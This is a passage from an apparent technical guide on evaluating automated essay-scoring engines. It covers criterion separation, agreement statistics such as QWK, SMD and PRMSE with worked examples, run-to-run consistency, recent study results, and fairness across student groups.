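The researchers then took 26 good answers and had another language model make them worse on one criterion at a time, for example by adding grammatical errors while leaving the spelling alone. Two trained raters compared each of the 104 resulting answers with its original and correctly named the altered criterion every time. For each criterion, the researchers calculated the average difference in the model's internal numbers between the original and altered answers. In the two longer tasks, these differences formed partly separate patterns for each criterion.

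In the main experiment, the researchers added one of these patterns to a model's calculations while it scored a spoiled answer. If the model controlled grammar and vocabulary separately, they expected the grammar pattern to raise the score of an answer with bad grammar more than the vocabulary pattern would. For five of the six criteria, adding the matching pattern raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But across all the comparisons, the matching pattern raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one did, or 1.74 per cent of its effect. Even in the seven models that agreed best with human raters, the difference was 0.011 points.

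Huang and colleagues conclude that good agreement with human raters does not show that a model can control each criterion independently. However, the experiment measured only the overall score, which is an important weakness. A model that judged grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the two scores could also give a higher total when researchers strengthened its vocabulary signal. The models were also poor scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores, and engines used in real tests have usually had more training.

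Human raters may not separate the criteria very well either. A rater's overall impression can influence the score for each criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. Huang and colleagues had only overall human scores, so they could not tell whether the models had reproduced this effect or had failed to separate criteria that raters keep apart.

Subject-matter experts can test whether grammar affects an engine's scores on other criteria without access to the inside of the model. They take perhaps 50 essays, add grammatical errors without changing anything else, and use the engine to score every criterion before and after. If the grammar score falls by 1.5 points and the argument score by 0.8, for example, grammar has affected the engine's argument score. The experts should also have trained raters score the same essays, with different raters seeing each version. If the raters' argument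 scores also fall by about 0.8, the engine is no worse than the raters, though the test still has a problem. If the raters' argument scores hardly change, the problem is in the engine.

Experts can also change the engine's instructions while keeping the essays the same. If they tell the engine to ignore spelling, misspelled essays should stop losing points for spelling. If the scores don't change, the written rubric affects the scoring less than the engine's developers think.

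Another solution is to build the separation into the engine. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts. A language model may rate a feature of one part, but this rating can affect the final score only through that part. Developers can then measure how much each part contributed. They still have to check that the model's rating of, say, vocabulary does not also depend on grammar.

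### Writing questions with the engine in mind

When a test is new, subject-matter experts can also prevent some scoring problems by changing the question. Madnani and Cahill give the example of a passage about a student whose name is unfamiliar to most test takers. Some will write "he" and others "she", which adds variation to the engine's training answers that has nothing to do with the skill the test measures. Madnani and Cahill suggest using a name that most people associate with one gender.

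This matters most for an engine that learns from sequences of words. It would treat "he shared his lunch" and "she shared her lunch" as partly different answers, although they contain the same idea. A training set of only a few hundred answers may include too few examples of each version. A modern language model is probably much less affected, but the ambiguity can still distract test takers.

Choosing only familiar names would limit who can appear in test passages. Experts could instead keep the unfamiliar name and use a pronoun early in the passage, as in "Ngozi put her books away". Test takers would then not have to guess, and the question would still measure the same skill.

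Some changes to a question that help an engine may alter the skill the question is meant to measure. For example, an engine can score an essay more easily if the question tells students to give exactly three reasons in three paragraphs, but students then no longer have to decide how to organise their argument. If the rubric gives credit for organisation, experts should reject the change even if it improves the engine's agreement with human raters.

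## Measuring how well the engine agrees with human raters

Developers need several statistics to compare an engine's scores with human scores on responses that were not used to train it. An engine can match most human scores exactly but still be too lenient, and a correct average does not show that it ranks students well.

### Four statistics

Suppose a human rater and an engine each score the same 100 short answers from 0 to 2. In this invented example, their scores compare as follows:

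| Human score | Engine gives 0 | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 45 | 35 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of responses that get the same score from both:

exact agreement = (15 + 35 + 25) ÷ 100 = 75 per cent.

Some researchers also report adjacent agreement, which treats scores up to one point apart as agreeing. Here it is 100 per cent, but that means little on such a short scale, because an engine that gave every answer a 1 would get the same result.

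Some exact matches are luck. If the engine handed out its 20 zeros, 45 ones and 35 twos at random, about 37 of them would match the rater's scores. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) allows for this and also penalises large disagreements more heavily:

QWK = 1 − D ÷ C,

where D is the average squared difference between the two scores and C is the average squared difference that random pairing would produce. In the table, 25 answers have scores one point apart and none are further apart, so D = 25 × 1² ÷ 100 = 0.25. To find C, developers multiply each row total by each column total and divide by 100, which gives the number of answers to expect in each cell by chance. About 50 answers would be one point apart and 13 would be two points apart, so C = (50 × 1² + 13 × 2²) ÷ 100 = 1.02. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.755.

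The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is almost the same here, at 0.757. But it would stay at 0.757 if the engine added a point to every score, whereas QWK would fall. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, uses QWK as its main measure and reports that QWK was also the most common measure in the studies it covers.

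The standardized mean difference (SMD) shows whether the engine is more lenient or harsher than the rater:

SMD = (engine mean − human mean) ÷ standard deviation of human scores = (1.15 − 1.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.07.

Some developers divide by a standard deviation pooled from both sets of scores, which makes almost no difference here.

QWK also depends on how much the responses vary. Suppose the rater and the engine both give a 1 to 88 answers out of 100 and both give a 0 to two. Of the other ten, five get a 0 from the rater and a 1 from the engine, and five get the reverse. Exact agreement is 90 per cent, but QWK is only 0.23, because pairing the scores at random would also produce few disagreements. *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing, avoids this problem by using squared differences without the correction for chance. But that measure can be too high. On a scale from 0 to 2, it would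 be 0.975 for these 100 answers, even though the engine gave a 0 to only two of the seven answers that the rater scored 0.

### Why rater error matters

A rater's score is only an estimate of the human true score, the average a response would receive from all qualified raters. When developers calculate QWK, they count every difference from the rater against the engine, even if the rater made the mistake. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) compares the engine with the true score instead:

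PRMSE = 1 − MSE(M, T) ÷ var(T),

where M is the engine's score, T is the human true score, MSE(M, T) is the average squared difference between them, and var(T) is the variance of the true scores. PRMSE is 1 if the engine predicts every true score perfectly and 0 if it does no better than giving every response the average score.

Nobody can observe true scores, but developers can estimate their variance by having two people independently score some of the responses. If the two raters' scores correlate at r, the variance of the true scores is r times the variance of the human scores. The rest of the variance in human scores is rater error, which developers subtract from the squared difference between the engine's scores and the rater's. The following table shows this calculation for the 100 short answers.

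| | Raters correlate at 0.80 | Raters correlate at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of human scores | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Variance of true scores | 0.392 | 0.294 |
| Rater error | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Squared difference, engine and rater | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Squared difference, engine and true score | 0.152 | 0.054 |
| PRMSE of the engine | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| PRMSE of one human rater | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| QWK, engine and rater | 0.755 | 0.755 |

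The engine's scores are the same in both columns, but the engine looks better when the raters are less reliable because more of the disagreement comes from their errors. Tian and colleagues recommend comparing the engine's PRMSE with that of a second human rater. By that comparison, the engine does worse than a second rater if the raters correlate at 0.80 and much better if they correlate at 0.60.

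This calculation assumes that the engine's errors are independent of the rater's errors. The assumption fails if developers test the engine on the same human scores they used to train it, or if the raters saw the engine's scores before giving their own. The engine and the rater then share some errors, so they disagree less, and subtracting the full rater error makes PRMSE too high. If the raters in the example correlated at only 0.40, the formula would give a PRMSE of 1.22, which is impossible and would mean that either the assumption was wrong or the sample was too small.

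Small samples are a serious problem for PRMSE. If 100 double-scored responses give a correlation of 0.80 between raters, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. That uncertainty alone would put the engine's PRMSE between 0.57 and 0.68. Researchers cannot calculate PRMSE at all from many public datasets. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, uses 977 Brazilian practice essays from a collection that gives one set of scores per essay and does not identify the raters.

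Rater error also limits how high QWK can go. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derived one ceiling for an engine that predicts true scores perfectly and another for an engine that makes as much error as a human rater. He also showed that the QWK between two raters can be lower than the ceiling for a perfect engine, because both raters make errors and the engine would make none. If two raters correlate at 0.60, an engine's correlation with either of them can reach the square root of 0.60, or about 0.77. It may therefore be unremarkable for an engine to agree with a rater more closely than another rater does.

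Developers can also change both statistics by rescaling the engine's scores. Suppose they pull the scores in the example towards the average, so that 0, 1 and 2 become 0.26, 0.99 and 1.72. With raters who correlate at 0.80, PRMSE rises from 0.61 to 0.72, but QWK falls from 0.755 to about 0.73. This rescaling reduces the average squared error but makes it harder for a strong answer to get full marks. Developers who report only the statistic that improved would hide this trade-off.

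### The usual thresholds

Many developers still use three limits that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in their 2012 framework. The table shows these limits and the invented engine's results.

| Limit | Reason for it | Invented engine |
|---|---|---|
| QWK or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70 | The engine accounts for about half the variance in human scores, since 0.70² = 0.49 | 0.755 |
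| QWK less than 0.10 below that between two raters | An engine may reach 0.70 and still be clearly worse than a rater | 0.045 lower if raters agree at 0.80; 0.155 higher if they agree at 0.60 |
| SMD below 0.15 in either direction | The engine should not be much more lenient or harsher than people | 0.07 |

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) still treats a QWK above 0.70 as generally acceptable and above 0.80 as strong.

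The invented engine passes all three tests, whichever raters it is compared with, but with the more reliable raters it accounts for only 61 per cent of the variance in true scores. Developers cannot see this from the rationale for 0.70, which concerns observed scores. About half the variance in observed scores is left unexplained, and developers cannot tell from QWK how much of that is the engine's error. Squaring QWK is also only an approximation, because QWK equals the correlation only when the engine and the rater have the same average and spread.

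The limit on the drop in QWK is easiest to meet when the human raters agree poorly with each other. If the human-human QWK is 0.60, an engine with a QWK of 0.51 would meet this limit but fail the 0.70 test. Developers should therefore apply both limits.

SMD has a different weakness, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. Even with an acceptable SMD, the engine can affect who passes. In the example, an SMD of 0.15 would mean an average difference of about 0.1 points, which the engine could produce by giving ten or eleven of the 100 test takers an extra point. If those people were just below the pass mark, they would all pass. Kucia and colleagues count a model as well aligned with human raters only if its QWK is close to 1 and its average bias is close to zero, which is a sensible minimum for any report.

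### Making an engine worse on purpose

In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) studied how PRMSE relates to students' final results. PRMSE had no accepted threshold at the time. They used data from an ETS English test that helps schools decide which pupils need language support. The 11,532 test takers answered 26 multiple-choice reading questions and six written ones.

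The researchers chose one written question, which asked pupils to describe a picture and was worth up to two points. ETS's engine had a PRMSE of 0.986 on this question, and two human raters' scores correlated at 0.823 on a sample of 568 responses. The researchers then made the engine's scores less accurate by adding random noise, shifting all the scores upwards, or spreading them out more. Each time, they recalculated every pupil's written-language score and performance level, using human scores for the other written questions. They also repeated the calculations for shorter tests, where the picture question had more influence.

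These are some of the results for the shortest test, in which the question accounted for 8.7 per cent of the points:

| Change to the engine's scores | PRMSE | QWK | Pupils at the same level as with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.896 | 98.8% |
| Moderate noise | 0.701 | 0.737 | 96.7% |
| Heavy noise | 0.464 | 0.565 | 90.0% |
| Large upward shift | 0.661 | 0.783 | 92.2% |
| Wider spread | 0.678 | 0.851 | 98.7% |

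The upward shift left QWK well above 0.70, but it moved nearly 8 per cent of pupils to a different level and cut the share at the lowest level from about 37 to 30 per cent. A developer who checked only QWK would have missed this. PRMSE was also an imperfect guide, because the shifted scores and the more widely spread ones had almost the same PRMSE but very different effects. The test's short length is probably part of the reason for these changes in level. Many pupils get the same total on a short test, so a small change in how totals become reported scores can move all of them across a boundary.

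The question accounted for only 4.65 per cent of the points on the full test, and 96.8 per cent of pupils stayed at the same level even with heavy noise in its scores. This doesn't show that the noisy scores were good, because, as Casabianca and colleagues point out, a single question should have little effect on the final result even if its scores are worthless. An engine that scores several of a test's questions may need a higher PRMSE on each one.

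From these results, the researchers suggested three ranges:

- **Below 0.70:** developers should avoid using the scores unless they have other evidence for them, such as correlations with outside measures of the same skill.
- **From 0.70 to about 0.95:** the decision depends on how much the engine contributes to the total score, what the consequences are for test takers, and what other evidence there is.
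- **Above 0.95:** the engine has little room to add construct-irrelevant variance that the human scores do not contain.

A PRMSE of 0.70 is not the same standard as a QWK of 0.70. The researchers argue for the PRMSE standard mainly because people often treat 0.70 as the minimum reliability for a human rater, and this reliability roughly equals the squared correlation between the rater's scores and the true scores. The guidelines are tentative because the experiment covered one question and an engine that began with almost perfect scores. The study does support the general rule that a short test needs a higher PRMSE than a long one.

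In the same paper, Casabianca and colleagues mention another question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. They do not explain the gap, but they take it as a warning that thresholds for the other statistics may not apply to PRMSE. Rater error cannot explain it, because allowing for rater error raises PRMSE, as in the worked example. If all three figures described the same scores for the same responses, a QWK of 0.86 would imply a PRMSE of at least 0.43, or at least 0.72 if the engine's scores also had the same spread as the human ones.

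The figures may therefore come from different sets of responses. The double-scored answers, for example, may have varied much less than the rest. One statistic may also have been calculated from rounded scores and the other from unrounded scores. Developers who get contradictory results should check both possibilities before deciding which statistic to trust.

### Repeated runs, prompts and models

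With a generative engine, developers also need to measure consistency by scoring the same responses several times with identical instructions, then with reworded instructions, and again whenever they change the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses "dependability" to mean how reproducible a score is over repeated runs, and describes it as "consistency, not correctness".

In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. The models rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as whether it included the right concepts, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They did not name the exact model versions.

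| Model | Reliability of one run | Reliability of the average of three runs | Identical scores in two runs | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.935 | 0.977 | 36% | 0.24 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 0.992 | 72% | 0.10 points |
| Qianwen | 0.945 | 0.981 | 41% | 0.21 points |

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which compare the differences between answers with the differences between runs. They are high because good and bad answers had very different scores, while the same answer's score usually changed only a little between runs. GPT gave an identical score on a second run only 36 per cent of the time, but the change can be small, since raising a single criterion by one point changes the average by 0.2. Even a change of that size could matter to a student close to a pass mark.

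Developers should also report reliability and agreement with human raters for the engine as they will use it. If they plan to run it once per response, the reliability of a three-run average overstates the reliability of their scores. *iRULER* (2026), which presents a writing tool, averaged five scoring runs per essay before comparing the results with expert scores. The resulting QWK applies to the average, and a single run might agree less well with the experts.

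The three models in Zhao and Li's study ranked the answers similarly, with correlations of about 0.90 between them, but they differed in severity. The researchers counted an average score of 3 or more as correct and compared the results with the dataset's official labels. Of the 250 answers labelled correct, GPT scored 77 of them below 3, DeepSeek 73 and Qianwen 125. A company that replaced GPT with Qianwen and kept the same pass mark would fail many more students who knew the answer. All three models were wrong about the same 89 answers, so comparing the models would not have exposed those errors. The study had no independent human ratings, and the official labels may miss finer differences in quality.

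*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used two human raters and seven language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students. The students did tasks from AP Chinese, an exam that can earn high school students college credit. Each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails.

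Generalizability theory separates the reasons why scores differ. For the story tasks, the researchers estimated these variances for a single score on a scale from 0 to 6:

| Reason for the difference | Human raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Some students write better overall | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Some students do better on one story than on the other | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Raters disagree about a student in general | 0.059 | 0.094 |
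| Raters disagree about a particular story, and remaining error | 0.068 | 0.311 |

The usual correlation between raters counts the first two rows as real differences in quality. It is (0.286 + 0.093) ÷ 0.506, or 0.75, for the human raters and 0.54 for the models. But a university wants to know how well a student writes in general, whichever story the exam sets. For that purpose, only the first row counts as a real difference, and the figures fall to 0.57 for the human raters and 0.39 for the models. Even perfect agreement between two raters about one story can't show how well a student writes in general, because the student might have done better on another.

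With two tasks of each kind and two raters, the reliability of the average score was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models. One person and two models were more reliable than three models. These estimates come from only 30 students and two human raters, and the models are several generations old. The figures for the models also measure whether different models rank students alike. A test that used only one model would need a separate study of whether that model gives the same response the same score each time.

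In the Cambridge-led study of psychology essays, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost identical marks when they scored the same essay at different times, according to 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Yet they often missed the examiners' grade bands, even though the researchers had varied the instructions, supplied full marking criteria and told the models what distribution of marks to expect. A company that checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have missed most of this inaccuracy.

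### Recent results from high-stakes writing tests

The French certification study shows how much the quality of the human scores affects the results. Wilkens and colleagues trained their engines to place essays at one of six levels, from beginner (A1) to near-native (C2). Their best engine was non-generative and combined a French variant of BERT with measured features of the text.

On the main set of essays, which had two human ratings each, this engine's QWK with the final levels was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for individual raters. But the raters had an advantage because their own scores had helped to determine those levels. A single rater had much less influence on the final levels of the 961 essays with at least nine ratings each. On those essays, the engine's QWK was 0.92, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two randomly chosen raters. The engine also matched the final level exactly on 67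 per cent of them, compared with 59 and 65 per cent for the two raters.

Better human scores probably account for part of the engine's improvement, as the PRMSE example suggests. But the two sets of essays also had different mixes of levels, which affects QWK. Even with a QWK of 0.92, the engine gave a third of the essays the wrong level, nearly always by one step. One step can decide the outcome for an applicant who needs a particular level for a residence permit.

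General-purpose models did less well in Estonia. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested them on 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from 2024 trial exams. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria, for up to 27 points in all. The researchers gave each model the rubric but no scored examples, and asked it to score one criterion at a time.

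| Year and model | Average difference from human scores | Average size of error | Totals within the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |
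| 12, GPT-4.1 with stricter instructions | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |

An SMD of zero is not enough to show that an engine agrees with human raters. On average, the o4-mini model was neither too lenient nor too harsh, but its scores were typically 2.7 points away from the human average. GPT-4.1 gave the older pupils about a third more points than people did, and telling it to be stricter hardly helped. The direction of the bias depends on the model. AI tools typically give higher marks than people, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), but both Gemini models were harsher than the Estonian raters in year 9.

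Between 32 and 64 per cent of the models' totals fell outside the range of the human scores, although Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models always stayed within it. The range was also generous. If one rater gave 2 and 1 on two criteria and the other gave 1 and 2, both totals would be 3, but the researchers would accept any total from 2 to 4. They did not report QWK, so nobody can directly compare these models with the French engine or check them against the 0.70 threshold. They used a simple set-up to show that the approach was feasible, and did not try to find the best model or instructions.

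*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that score children's short answers, brings together 890 QWK values, but they all come from the same ten questions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will do equally well on a new question.

### High agreement for the wrong reasons

Even a PRMSE of 1 would show only that an engine predicts the average score qualified raters would give. Any shortcut that all the raters share, such as rewarding five tidy paragraphs, is part of the human true score. A PRMSE of 1 also would not show that the test covers enough of the skill, as Christodoulou and Wheadon's spelling test illustrates.

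An engine may also score most essays correctly using a method that fails for certain people. Wilkens and colleagues found essays that human raters had placed at B1, an intermediate level, for their fluency and good sentence structure. The engine placed them at A1 because they contained many misspelled words. One writer wrote "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag), which a French speaker can work out by reading it aloud. Such essays were too few to have much effect on the QWK of 0.92.

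The same can happen to a small group of test takers, so developers also need to read the essays on which the engine and the raters disagree most. In the French study, the researchers did this and found a writer who had systematically replaced "e" with "è", perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A native speaker could easily understand the essay, but the engine could not score it properly.

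## Checking fairness to groups and the handling of unusual responses

An engine's average score can look right because errors in favour of one group cancel errors against another. The invented engine that scored 100 short answers had a standardized mean difference (SMD) from the human rater of 0.07, well inside the usual limit of 0.15. Suppose that 80 of the test takers are native speakers of English and 20 are still learning it. The engine gives the native speakers nine points too many in total and the learners four points too few. If developers use the same standard deviation for both groups, the SMD is +0.16 for the native speakers and −0.29 for the learners. The overall figure is the weighted average:

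0.80 × 0.16 + 0.20 × (−0.29) = 0.07.

The learners lose an average of a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 2, and a developer who calculates only the overall SMD will not notice. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives 0.10 as an example limit for each student group, and this engine would exceed it for both groups.

### Three tests that can disagree

Group SMD shows whether an engine scores a group too high or too low on average. Accuracy by group shows how large the errors are, regardless of direction. Developers can also compare test takers from different groups who have the same human true score, because a fair engine should give these groups the same score on average.

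Accuracy alone would reveal little about the invented engine. Suppose it matches the human score for 76 per cent of the native speakers and 70 per cent of the learners. The gap is modest, but five of the engine's six errors on learners' responses lower the score, while 14 of its 19 errors on native speakers' responses raise it. Developers typically run or report only the group SMD, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024).

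*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) showed how these tests can contradict one another. The researchers used 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, which human raters had scored from 1 to 4. The speakers were evenly divided among six first languages. The researchers first simulated an engine by adding random noise to the human scores, so that it could not respond to anyone's first language. Its scores correlated 0.83 with the human scores. Even so, the SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers.

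The cause was the engine's inaccuracy. A formula that predicts scores from noisy information pulls its predictions towards the overall average. This mostly lowered the scores of German speakers, whose human scores averaged 3.35, and mostly raised those of Japanese speakers, whose human scores averaged 2.29. When the researchers compared groups with identical distributions of human scores, the SMDs fell below 0.02. German speakers would still be harmed, since their average would drop to 3.16. To fix this, developers would need to make the engine more accurate at the ends of the scale, rather than look for something unusual in how German speakers talk.

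The researchers then built three real engines and calculated how much of the variation in each engine's errors the speakers' first language explained.

| Engine | Correlation with human scores | Explained by first language, all speakers | Explained by first language, at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formula with 77 features | 0.71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| A separate formula for each first language | 0.72 | Not significant | 13.5% |
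| One formula with the 34 features that varied least by language | 0.67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |

The separate formulas give different scores to equally proficient speakers, which Loukina and colleagues consider unacceptable in a high-stakes international test. These formulas still look best if developers check only group averages, because each is centred on its own group. Removing the features that varied most by language reduced the differences in scores between equally proficient speakers, but it made scoring somewhat less accurate and increased the differences in group averages. The researchers conclude that an engine can pass every fairness check only if it predicts human scores perfectly or all groups have the same distribution of scores.

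There is a further complication, because they compared speakers with the same human score, which is not the same as the same true score. Two raters' scores on this test correlated at only 0.66. A German speaker who gets a 3 is more likely to have had a harsh rater than a lenient one, since German speakers usually do better, and the reverse holds for a Japanese speaker. The standard estimate is

estimated true score = group average + reliability × (human score − group average).

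If the reliability is 0.66 in both groups, the estimated true score is 3.12 for the German speaker and 2.76 for the Japanese speaker. An engine that gave every response its true score would therefore give German speakers about 0.36 points more than Japanese speakers with the same human score, and it would seem biased. The gap for the 77-feature engine was about 0.49 points, so rater error could account for much of it. Developers can separate rater error from engine bias only if at least some of the responses have several human scores.

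### How e-rater scored different groups

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared ETS's e-rater with human raters on GRE and TOEFL essays by gender, ethnicity and country. According to the summary in *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012), the differences were generally not large, but the researchers thought them too substantial to ignore. For certain groups, e-rater tended to give well-organised essays with flawed grammar higher scores than human raters did.

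FutureEd reports that e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL essay scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. On one type of GRE essay, it scored test takers from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, from TOEFL Resources, quotes Les Perelman, who takes this as a sign that coaching and gaming work on e-rater.

Memorised text is a likely cause. Raters who reviewed GRE essays for ETS often found ready-made passages and text copied from the question in essays from China, according to the extract in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) offer an explanation for why people and the engine scored such essays differently. The raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater added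 up weighted features. For example, a rater might decide that an essay that never answers the question cannot earn more than a 2, whereas in a weighted sum polished paragraphs can make up for the missing answer.

These differences did not harm GRE test takers' results, because ETS used e-rater only to check the human score and set limits on how far the two scores could differ. A test scored by the engine alone would not have had this protection.

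### Group differences in language-model scores

Newer engines can instead score essays too low. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS researchers had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by American students. Its scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. The model scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower.

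This may be a response to ethnicity, but the effect that Loukina and colleagues simulated could also produce it. Asian American students had the highest human average, 4.3, which was 0.6 points above the overall average. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only about 0.6 points for each extra point from human raters, the students with the best essays would lose the most relative to their human scores, and Asian American students would lose about 0.24 points more than average. The published averages cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a developer would have to repeat the check for any newer one.

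In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, extra training on 480 scored essays. The model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. ETS had published the human ratings of these essays only as low, medium or high bands. The model's agreement with those bands, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.70.

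Within each band that people had assigned (low, medium or high), the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The model also differed in how often it changed an essay's band. It moved 51 per cent of the European group's low essays up to medium, compared with 34 per cent of the East Asian group's.

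The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52). Yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to features of first languages that should not affect the score, or the European group may have written better essays within each band, a difference the broad bands would hide.

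His own figures make the second explanation more plausible than it first appears:

| First language | Essays in the high band, by human rating | Model's score compared with the band average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
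| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The two columns correlate at 0.94. A group with many strong writers will usually have stronger writers within each band too, so even an unbiased engine would produce a pattern like this. Proficiency also explains the results for Hindi and Italian better than a division between Europe and East Asia does. But the correlation does not rule out bias, because human raters and the model might both favour the same kinds of English. As Gayed says, researchers would need ETS's original half-point scores or new human ratings to settle the question.

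He also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained on TOEFL essays scored all four language groups tested too leniently, German speakers most of all. The agreement between two different models suggests that the cause lies in the essays or the bands human raters assigned, rather than in one model.

In the French certification study, Wilkens and colleagues applied the three measures from Loukina and colleagues and found no bias by gender, usual language or task in their main set of essays. They found small biases by language and task only in essays on which the human raters had agreed poorly. Whether an engine is fair to a group may therefore be hardest to judge on essays that people also struggle to score.

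Developers should not use a comparison of datasets in place of a comparison of groups. In tests by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B with short instructions scored English learners' essays 0.66 points too low on average, and essays from a general sample of American students 0.39 points too low. But the learners' essays came with a different rubric and scale, which may explain the difference better than who wrote the essays.

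### Texas's results by student group

The most detailed public results for a live school test are in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Human raters scored a random sample of about a tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. The agency then compared the two sets of scores for seven overlapping groups. These are the averages for the eight essay questions, with a positive SMD where the engine scored higher than people:

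| Students | QWK, conventions | SMD, conventions | QWK, ideas | SMD, ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | +0.04 |
| Male | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.89 | +0.03 |
| Black | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| Latino | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| White | 0.82 | −0.03 | 0.87 | +0.02 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| Emergent bilingual (still learning English) | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.87 | +0.04 |

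Every essay question met the agency's limits for every group. Among the 16 short-answer questions, one in grade 10 failed for two groups, although it had passed for all students together. For emergent bilingual students, two human raters agreed exactly on 83.6 per cent of the answers, but the engine and the human raters agreed exactly on only 77.8 per cent. The drop for male students was almost as large. Both drops exceeded the limit of 5.25 percentage points.

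These results are good evidence against a large, general bias relative to human raters. They are weaker evidence about individual questions, because averaging over eight essays can hide differences between them. On the grade 3 essay, the engine's conventions scores were 0.15 standard deviations too low for White students, which is at the limit, and 0.08 too low for emergent bilingual students. The agency did not compare students with equal true scores, and its tables have no rows for Asian students or students with disabilities.

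The agency also left out answers with a condition code, a label for blank, copied or otherwise unusual responses. The group tables therefore would not show whether the engine wrongly applied these codes more often to emergent bilingual students' answers. A table of how often each group's answers get a code, and how often people disagree with the code, would show this.

### If the human scores are biased

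All three tests use human scores as the standard. If raters take half a point off every essay in a non-standard dialect and the engine learns to do the same, it can still pass all three. Using true scores does not help, because a deduction that every rater makes is part of the true score. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that human scores may be biased, but set the problem aside for simplicity.

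A gap between groups in the human scores does not prove that the raters were biased. Raters for the ASAP 2.0 set of American essays received anti-bias training and still gave somewhat higher scores to Asian and Pacific Islander students than to Black students. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that unequal schooling may explain such differences. If so, scores from an engine that removed the gap would misrepresent what students had learned.

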